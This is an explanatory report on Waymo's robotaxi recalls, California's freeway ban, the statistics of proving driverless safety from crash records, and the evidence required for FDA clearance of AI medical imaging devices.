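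Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that in May his robotaxi sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July describes an update that improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote agents more ability to help a car that has entered one. The agent's help depends on the car slowing down, because at 65 mph it covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. An agent who needs that long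 to look and reply can help the car leave the works but can hardly stop it from entering.

According to press reports, Waymo returned to freeways in July, a little later than the date in the filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list the next known closed-lane incidents, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. If none occurred between the return and October, the repaired cars drove for about 14 weeks without entering a closed lane and then did so 11 times in less than six weeks. The published accounts don't establish why. Waymo may have been driving more freeway miles by then, a later release may have weakened the repair, or the autumn closures may have differed from those in the tests.

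On 5 November three of the cars entered the same active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass police vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them across all lanes. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down.

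Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The 11 events are few compared with more than half a million trips a week, but most trips don't involve a closed freeway lane. A more useful figure would be the share of encountered closures that the cars entered, which Waymo has not published. "Isolated" also poorly describes three cars in one closure. A connected fleet, unlike human drivers, could have the first car to enter a closure, or the first agent to notice, trigger a warning to every car behind it.

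### A ban on one kind of road

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department said the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active roadworks where people were present. It noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective measures.

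In 2026 California gained the power to restrict part of an operation. In 2023, by contrast, the DMV stopped all of Cruise's driverless service. Waymo's cars could continue on city streets while its freeway service, which had the known fault, was suspended, so the public kept most of the service. A regulator may act sooner when a smaller penalty is available. The risk is that it will also use the smaller penalty for a fault that affects more than one kind of road, as the failure to respond to police vehicles on I-280 may.

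The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo also stopped its commercial freeway rides in other states, but told the Associated Press that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

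On 19 November the company filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no final remedy for it by the end of the month and was keeping its cars off freeways. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The company told Engadget that such recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

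### Was the car where it was supposed to be?

When a car fails inside its operational design domain (ODD), the developer needs to improve the software or shrink the ODD. A failure outside the ODD is a fault in whatever should have kept the car away. Conditions outside the ODD can also arise during a trip, so the car needs a fallback. Waymo has not published a complete ODD for each city, so the table below is based on where the company chose to drive.

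| Condition | Relation to the ODD | Could Waymo know before the trip? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Inside | Broadly, from school hours and bus routes |
| Planned freeway closure | Inside until Waymo excluded it | Often, if the list of closures is accurate |
| Police traffic break | Arises during the trip | No |
| Flooded road | Partly excluded since April 2026, but can arise during the trip | Only as a forecast |
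| Citywide power cut | Arises during the trip | No |

School buses are the clearest case, because they stop on ordinary streets every weekday and a company that drives there in the morning has chosen to encounter them. Freeway closures are harder to classify, because a planned closure can start late, move or be missing from the list. Waymo has had difficulty excluding them. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the three events of 9 November came three days after the company had narrowed its operating conditions to reduce encounters with closures. Excluding closures depends on good information about them, so the car also has to recognise closures that are missing from its data.

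Flooding shows the same limit. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, and the final remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Forecasts can help keep cars away from many floods, but the car must also be able to stop on its own because heavy rain can flood an underpass in the middle of a trip.

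### How engineers test a repair

Engineers usually start by running the recorded sensor data through the old software, to confirm that it makes the same mistake, and then through the new version. This replay is accurate only while both versions behave the same way. Suppose the recorded car waits eight seconds and then drives past the bus. The new software keeps the car stopped, but from the ninth second the recording shows the view from a car that has moved. A simulator then has to generate the sensor data the stopped car would have recorded and the reactions of the drivers behind it.

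A successful replay shows that the software no longer fails in that one case. The engineers then vary the case by changing the angle of approach, the number of lanes, the light, the traffic behind and what hides the stop arm. The Atlanta car needed a test with the lights out of view. The car on East Oltorf Street needed one with a wrong answer from a remote agent. Each run should continue until the bus has driven away, because a test that ends when the car stops would have passed both of them. (A test of the officer directing traffic would have to last until after something had blocked the car's view of him.)

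Engineers then check that the repairs made nothing else worse. The school-bus repair makes a car less likely to move out of the way, so it might now block an ambulance. The freeway repair gives cones more weight relative to other hazards, so a few stray cones might make a car brake hard in fast traffic. Engineers run the old and new versions on a large library of situations and examine each one where the results differ. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 situations and the new one fails 60. The new version is clearly better overall, but it may have corrected 60 failures and introduced 20, and those 20 could be more dangerous than the ones it corrected. This check is supposed to catch problems like the school-bus fault, which the August 2025 release introduced.

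The last step is to release the update gradually and monitor how it performs on the road. Waymo released the school-bus update in stages, and field monitoring had found the first event that it links to the recall. But when a failure is rare, vehicles must encounter the relevant conditions many times before the absence of failures is strong evidence of a fix. Even if no lane-closure failures occurred during the fourteen weeks on the freeways, that did not show that the fault was gone.

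The public record contains almost nothing about the first three steps. The school-bus filing covers them only with the phrase "following successful validation". The freeway filing lists what the update improves but gives no test results. NHTSA has asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to school buses, and for the measures and criteria used to judge them. Without Waymo's answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests left out the situations that caused the later violations or reproduced them badly.

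The fourth step is visible mainly because sources outside the company (bus cameras, passengers and drivers with phones) supplied much of the evidence. Koopman counts two failed fixes for the school-bus problem and asks how anyone can have confidence the next time a company announces that a fault is fixed. The company could partly answer this by stating beforehand how many stopped buses its cars must encounter, and with how few violations, before it calls the repair a success.

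### Whether to keep driving in the meantime

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Waymo refused. It has been more cautious on freeways, where it restricted its own service in April, May and November 2026.

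Waymo defended itself by citing its overall record, claiming twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Keeping its cars off the road at school times would have moved many passengers into cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Five human drivers passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street as the Waymo car did. A reader commenting on Koopman's article similarly argued that cars that are safer overall may be worth accepting even if they are worse in a few rare situations.

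Waymo says that its cars do better than people, but Koopman roughly estimates that their rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times the human rate. Neither has published how often the cars meet a stopped school bus, which would settle the question. NHTSA has asked for that figure for every vehicle. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. An average that includes drivers who ignore stop arms is an easy standard, whereas the competent and careful driver of UN Regulation No. 185 would almost never ignore one. Koopman also says that 2% of ticketed drivers in Austin offend again, while every copy of faulty software will repeat the offence until somebody fixes it.

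The overall record would be a stronger defence if stopping the service had been the only alternative. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using school bus tracking apps to keep the cars away from the buses. Either would have kept most of the service running. The second would have been much cheaper than taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day, though it would have depended on accurate bus locations. He also proposes a penalty points system for driverless fleets, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop or to exclude a condition from its ODD. California reached much the same result on freeways through its permits. Koopman found no sign that Texas had taken any action over the school buses.

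## Waymo's crash record: how many miles are enough

Waymo answered criticism of its school-bus failures by citing its overall crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is enough miles to support such a claim about injuries, but the record is much weaker evidence about deaths, and weaker still about conditions the cars rarely encounter.

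Driving on public roads works as a random test. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a car meets situations there about as often as they naturally occur. Road miles can therefore give a crash rate, which scenario tests alone can't. But rare events take a great many miles to appear.

### The rule of three

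A fleet that drives *n* miles without a death may still have a true death rate above zero, because it may have been lucky. We can use its record to set an upper limit on that rate, above which driving *n* miles without a death would take implausible luck.

1. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*).
2. Set that chance at 5%, so e^(−*rn*) = 0.05.
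3. Taking logarithms gives *rn* = ln 20, which is 2.996.
4. The rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. A fleet with a rate above 3/*n* would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. The actual rate may be far lower.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years.

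One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

If a fleet really had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would have between four and five deaths over 500 million miles, compared with between five and six for human drivers. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Over 5 billion miles, the totals would be about 43 and 54. A count of 43 typically varies by about its square root, 6.6, so a difference of 11 is just large enough to pass a 95% test.

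The difference grows in proportion to the miles, but random variation grows only with their square root. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the miles needed. If a fleet is 20% better, there is only an even chance of proving it even after 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, and that proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

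A large improvement is much easier to prove, but RAND's formula doesn't work here. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes to count. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that a fleet with 80% fewer deaths would have an 87% chance of proving itself better than human drivers after about 580 million miles. A commercial fleet of several thousand cars can drive that far in a reasonable time, but a hundred test cars could not.

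Testing injury rates takes far less driving than testing death rates because injuries are far more common. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that autonomous vehicles match human drivers, and showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles.

### What Waymo has published

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. At least five of the study's six authors work for Waymo.

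Waymo applies the same methods to newer data on its website. The table covers driving up to June 2026 and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates and reductions, and the intervals with the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses, treating the human rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
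|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 |

Three crashes can support a conclusion, because even the upper end of the interval corresponds to only about nine crashes, 85% fewer than 58.

Results for single cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so the rule of three puts its rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper limit of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22. When Waymo first announced its Atlanta results, it said that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the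 miles it had driven there by then (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026). A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of having none over those miles.

The reductions also vary by type of crash. These are the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
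| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and other drivers seem to cause most of them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit research body, found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On these figures, Waymo's cars are rear-ended less often than human drivers are, although a robotaxi that braked abruptly might be expected to be hit more often.

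### Finding comparable human drivers

The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

Comparisons of crash rates need to account for where the miles were driven. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. They do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs, so their city-wide rate is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre has a rate of four. That is higher than the human average, but human drivers with the same mix of roads as the fleet would have a rate of five.

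The adjustment can be large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes an analysis of driverless cars in San Francisco. The areas used for early testing had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate adjusted for where they drove was over 30% above the county's. Scanlon and his co-authors all work for Waymo, and the higher human rate favours their employer, but the reasoning is sound.

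Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts crashed vehicles, because it includes only the fleet's own cars and miles. American police records for 2022 give 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first figure as a benchmark would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

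### What outsiders have found

Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash so that other researchers can repeat the calculation. IIHS did its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. Teoh and colleagues took the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, NHTSA, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

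Of the 159 crashes kept in the analysis, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury-crash rate was 81% lower. The overall figure implies a human rate of about 4 crashes per million miles. Because there were only 64 Waymo crashes, the true overall reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76% through chance alone.

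The 81% reduction for injuries is close to Waymo's own figure and supports it well. The results by city agree less well. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes, and a crash rate 4% above that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and its data stop in 2024, so its figures need not match Waymo's. Still, a single figure such as 68% or 82% doesn't show how much the result depends on the city and the kind of crash.

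The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo either. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that companies write about their own cars, and Waymo's website quotes an IIHS officer in a section on its research partners. No other operator publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for Waymo's rivals.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers. For turns across another vehicle's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more often, but it agrees in direction with Waymo's finding that these kinds of crash fell the most. Jang classified the reports with a language model that chose the right crash type only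 74% of the time, though checks suggest that its errors don't explain the result for single-vehicle crashes.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not publish deaths separately, because it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. The table shows what each possible number of fatal crashes would mean after 271.3 million miles.

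| Fatal crashes | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

The American death rate in 2024 was 1.20 per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo's mileage would therefore be barely enough to show a lower rate even if there had been no fatal crashes. The comparison would also be rough, because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashed vehicles and includes freeways, country roads, lorries and motorcycles.

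There is indirect evidence that the cars prevent deaths. If fatal crashes made up the same share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers, a 95% fall in serious crashes would mean a similar fall in deaths. This assumption is plausible, since speeding and drink-driving cause many fatal crashes and Waymo's software is designed to do neither. But nobody has tested it, and software could have a rare fault that usually kills. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results come from the company's own simulation and depend on how accurately it modelled the other road users.

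Waymo said in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, its total would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. If its cars really have 80% fewer deaths, the data would then probably show directly that they do better than RAND's benchmark.

### Where the comparison could go wrong

By a federal estimate, 60% of human drivers' crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to the police. Waymo, by contrast, had to report even trivial contacts until 2025, when NHTSA brought the damage threshold for companies closer to the one for human drivers. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles rather than 3.77, and Waymo's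 would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

Some injuries in driverless crashes may also be under-reported. Jang found that the written descriptions of 7.5% of driverless injury crashes never mentioned the injury, although another field on the form recorded it. Researchers who relied on the descriptions alone would miss those cases.

Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to be injured. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of human crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car carried passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The airbag reply is stronger, because airbag deployments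 show the same 82% reduction. As a rough check, multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 44/28 gives 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate.

Roads and weather are harder to match. Analysts quoted in Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Using human crashes from the same areas accounts for much of this difference. None of the cities gets appreciable snow, so neither set of figures includes driving in it. But Waymo can suspend service when streets flood, while many people drive anyway. Suppose 2% of human miles are in storms, at three times the usual crash rate. Leaving out those miles would lower the human rate by only about 4%, far too little to explain the gap between human and Waymo crash rates. Waymo cannot yet adjust for time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

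The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many people in old cars. That average is the right comparison for forecasting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it is too lenient for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. Waymo has modelled an alert, sober driver for its own tests, but there is no crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. The age of the cars matters less. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

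Software changes are a more serious problem, because the rule of three assumes a steady rate and Zhao and colleagues warn that updates can break that assumption. Waymo pools the miles from every software version. It replies that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its results have also been stable. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at 220 million miles, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

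However, a crash record pooled across software versions is a poor way to detect a bad update. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled during the last 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. At 4 million miles a week, a new version needs about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash before its rate can be shown to be below the human rate using the rule of three, and developers may well replace it sooner. The pooled record is therefore evidence that Waymo's development process has worked well so far, which is a reason to expect the next version to be safe, but it does not test that version.

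Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so combining the two can make a fleet look safer than it is. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways. A fleet that drives no better, but covers 30% of its miles on freeways, would have a rate of 3.1 and look 22% safer than city drivers. Waymo says it avoids this by analysing only surface streets until it has enough freeway miles to study separately. That is fair, but the 82% and 95% figures therefore don't measure safety on freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks.

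### One mile in a thousand

Even a fair average can hide a dangerous condition. The hypothetical fleet below drives 100 million miles, and one mile in every thousand is in a rare condition, such as near roadworks at night.

| | Miles | Crashes with human drivers | Crashes with the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 99.9 million | 370 | 60 |
| Rare condition | 0.1 million | 2 | 10 |
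| Total | 100 million | 372 | 70 |

The fleet has 81% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but five times as many in the rare condition. A city that replaced all its drivers with this fleet would have 302 fewer crashes, but a passenger travelling in the rare condition would still be safer with a human driver.

The fleet could do far worse than this in the rare condition, with 312 crashes, or one every 320 miles, before its total rose to the human level.

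A low average crash rate does limit how much harm a rare condition can have done so far. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles, so no single condition can have caused more than that. The limit holds only while the condition stays rare. If the invented fleet moved to a city where the condition was present in one mile in 20, and its crash rates with and without the condition stayed the same, it would have about 560 crashes in 100 million miles instead of 70.

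The average also cannot show that the cars handle the condition safely. A thousandth of Waymo's mileage is about 271,000 miles. Even if the cars had driven all of those miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on their rate of such crashes in that condition would be 11 per million miles, more than 50 times the human average. The injury data would also omit errors that injure nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane.

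Counting a car's encounters with a condition gives much stronger evidence of how it handles that condition than counting miles. If Waymo's cars encountered 3,000 lane closures and never entered a closed lane, the rule of three would put their failure rate below one in a thousand closures with 95% confidence, however many miles they had driven in between.

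## FDA clearance: what an AI-enabled medical device must show before sale

Most of the evidence about Waymo's safety comes from public roads, because no federal agency had to approve its cars first. American medical devices usually face their main test earlier. A company that wants to sell software for reading scans must normally show its test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any hospital can buy the product. How much it must show depends on the risk to patients and on whether a similar device is already on sale. (Some software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device, so hospitals can use it without FDA review.)

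### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The counts in the table come from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko's September 2026 analysis of the FDA's list.

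| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, with a similar device already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective | 21 |

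The FDA has authorised 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices, 96% of them through the 510(k) route and 76% for radiology. It authorised six in 2015 and 335 in 2025. The total is approximate because, as Carey explains in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency identifies these devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and checking how it has classified each device.

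The 510(k) route is popular because it is the cheapest. A maker compares its device with the predicate on intended use, technology and performance, and usually doesn't need a new clinical trial. The route also becomes available to more devices over time. Once the FDA has accepted a new type of device through De Novo, later makers can use that device as their predicate, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*.

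Equivalence is a relative standard, so performance can decline when each device becomes the predicate for the next. Suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 90%, and each successor is two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. A reviewer might reasonably accept each small difference. After five steps, sensitivity would be 80%, although nobody had decided that 80% was good enough. The FDA can prevent this by setting "special controls" for a type of device, which can include performance tests that every later device of that type must pass.

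### How an imaging device earns its clearance

Consider a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its maker would typically test it in this order:

1. The engineers freeze the software, including the threshold above which it raises an alert.
2. They collect stored X-rays from several hospitals, preferably ones that supplied no training images. Here the set has 500 patients with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without.
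3. Several radiologists label each image independently, and a further expert settles any disagreements. These labels are the reference standard, against which the maker scores the software.
4. The software reads all 1,500 images. It finds 460 of the 500 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 92%.
5. The maker repeats the calculation for subgroups, such as older patients, women, each racial group, each make of X-ray machine and each degree of severity.
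6. For some devices, clinicians also read a set of images with and without the software.

Stored images make this test quick and safe, since no patient's treatment depends on the result. But the 92% figure is only as reliable as the images and labels used to calculate it.

Severity has a large effect on sensitivity. Suppose 400 of the 500 patients had a large collapse, which is easy to see, and the software found 392 of them (98%), but it found only 68 of the 100 small ones (68%). The overall result of 92% is correct for the patients in the test, but the same software would have a sensitivity of 83% in a hospital where half of the collapses are small.

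Errors in the labels can distort the result in either direction. If the experts labelled all 500 collapsed lungs correctly but also mistook 50 healthy lungs for collapsed ones, a perfect program would find 500 of 550 and appear to have a sensitivity of only 91%. Errors that inflate the result are harder to notice. If the radiologists and the software both overlook very small collapses, the software's misses are counted as correct answers. A CT scan taken the same day would give a better reference, but only some patients have one, and they tend to be sicker than the rest.

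A study of clinicians comes closer to measuring what happens in practice. Radiologists usually read the same images twice, once with the software and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget them. Suppose they find 80 of 100 collapsed lungs without the software and 87 with it, while the software alone finds 92. The software has helped, but the radiologists must have dismissed some of its correct alerts. A full study would also count the extra false alarms they accepted. It still can't show how they would behave on a busy night shift after a year of trusting the software. Measuring the attention of Tesla's drivers involves the same difficulty.

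Different types of software also need different tests. Carey reports that the FDA distinguishes software that points out suspicious areas from software that scores an area the doctor has already chosen. A program of the second type could score areas very accurately but be useless for finding them.

### Seventeen out of twenty

Suppose 20 of the 500 patients with a collapsed lung had their X-ray taken on an old portable machine, and the software detected the collapse in 17 of them. That is a sensitivity of 85%, a little below the overall 92%. But with only 20 patients, the true sensitivity for X-rays from these machines could be very different.

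A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. The lower end here is the sensitivity at which the software would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 17 or more of the 20, and the upper end is the sensitivity at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 17 or fewer. The table gives the interval for the same 85% sensitivity in subgroups of different sizes.

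| Patients with a collapsed lung in the subgroup | Found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 62% to 97% |
| 100 | 85 | 76% to 91% |
| 400 | 340 | 81% to 88% |

A sample of 20 patients is too small to show whether the software does better on the portable machine than elsewhere or misses 38 of every 100 collapsed lungs there, nearly five times the overall miss rate. If its true sensitivity on that machine were 75%, it would still have about a 23% chance of finding at least 17 of the 20. A statement that the test "found no significant difference" between machines would be true but very weak evidence that the machines gave equally good results.

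The maker needs about 100 patients before the interval excludes 92%, and finding them can be laborious. If 5% of a hospital's chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung and the portable machine took 4% of those, the maker would have to search about 50,000 X-rays to find 100 suitable ones. Collecting extra images from that machine would take much less work, but someone would first have to suspect that the machine is a problem.

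As in driving, some weaknesses can appear only when several conditions combine. Three age bands, two sexes, five racial groups, four makes of machine and three degrees of severity form 360 combinations, so 500 patients average fewer than two per combination. Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a maker tests 20 independent subgroups at the 5% significance level and the software works equally well in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

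### What the public record contains

In a *JAMA Network Open* study, George Siontis and colleagues examined the public documents for all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. *Study* (Hayes, 2025), an article for regulatory professionals, reports the main figures. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 devices (55.9%). For almost a quarter, the maker stated that it had done no such study, and for almost 20%, the documents did not specify whether it had.

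Even the 505 studies often lacked basic details. The most common design was retrospective (38.2%), meaning the researchers used existing records or images, but many summaries did not state the design. Only 145 gave information by sex (16% of all 903 devices) and 117 by age (13%). Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve (AUC) were usually missing too, so a hospital could not compare two products even on accuracy.

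In a later review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for evidence that the software helps patients by searching for prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow what happens to them. Of 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and three had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Most of the studies were observational, with small groups of similar patients, and often excluded vulnerable people. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

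The figure of three in 1,357 isn't a fair measure of how many devices lack adequate testing. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber needs to measure it accurately, and a trial large enough to detect its effect on deaths might be impossible. The figure is more worrying for software that claims to speed up treatment or catch disease earlier, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the result.

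### Not done, or not published

Both reviews relied on public records, but the FDA sees the maker's whole submission. The agency has said its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A figure can therefore be missing from a public summary for several reasons, and these call for different remedies.

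| What the public documents show | What may have happened | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did no clinical performance study | It tested the device in other ways, such as on artificial test objects | A new study, if the device needs one |
| Nothing about a study | The maker did one, or it did not | Publication of the submission's test results |
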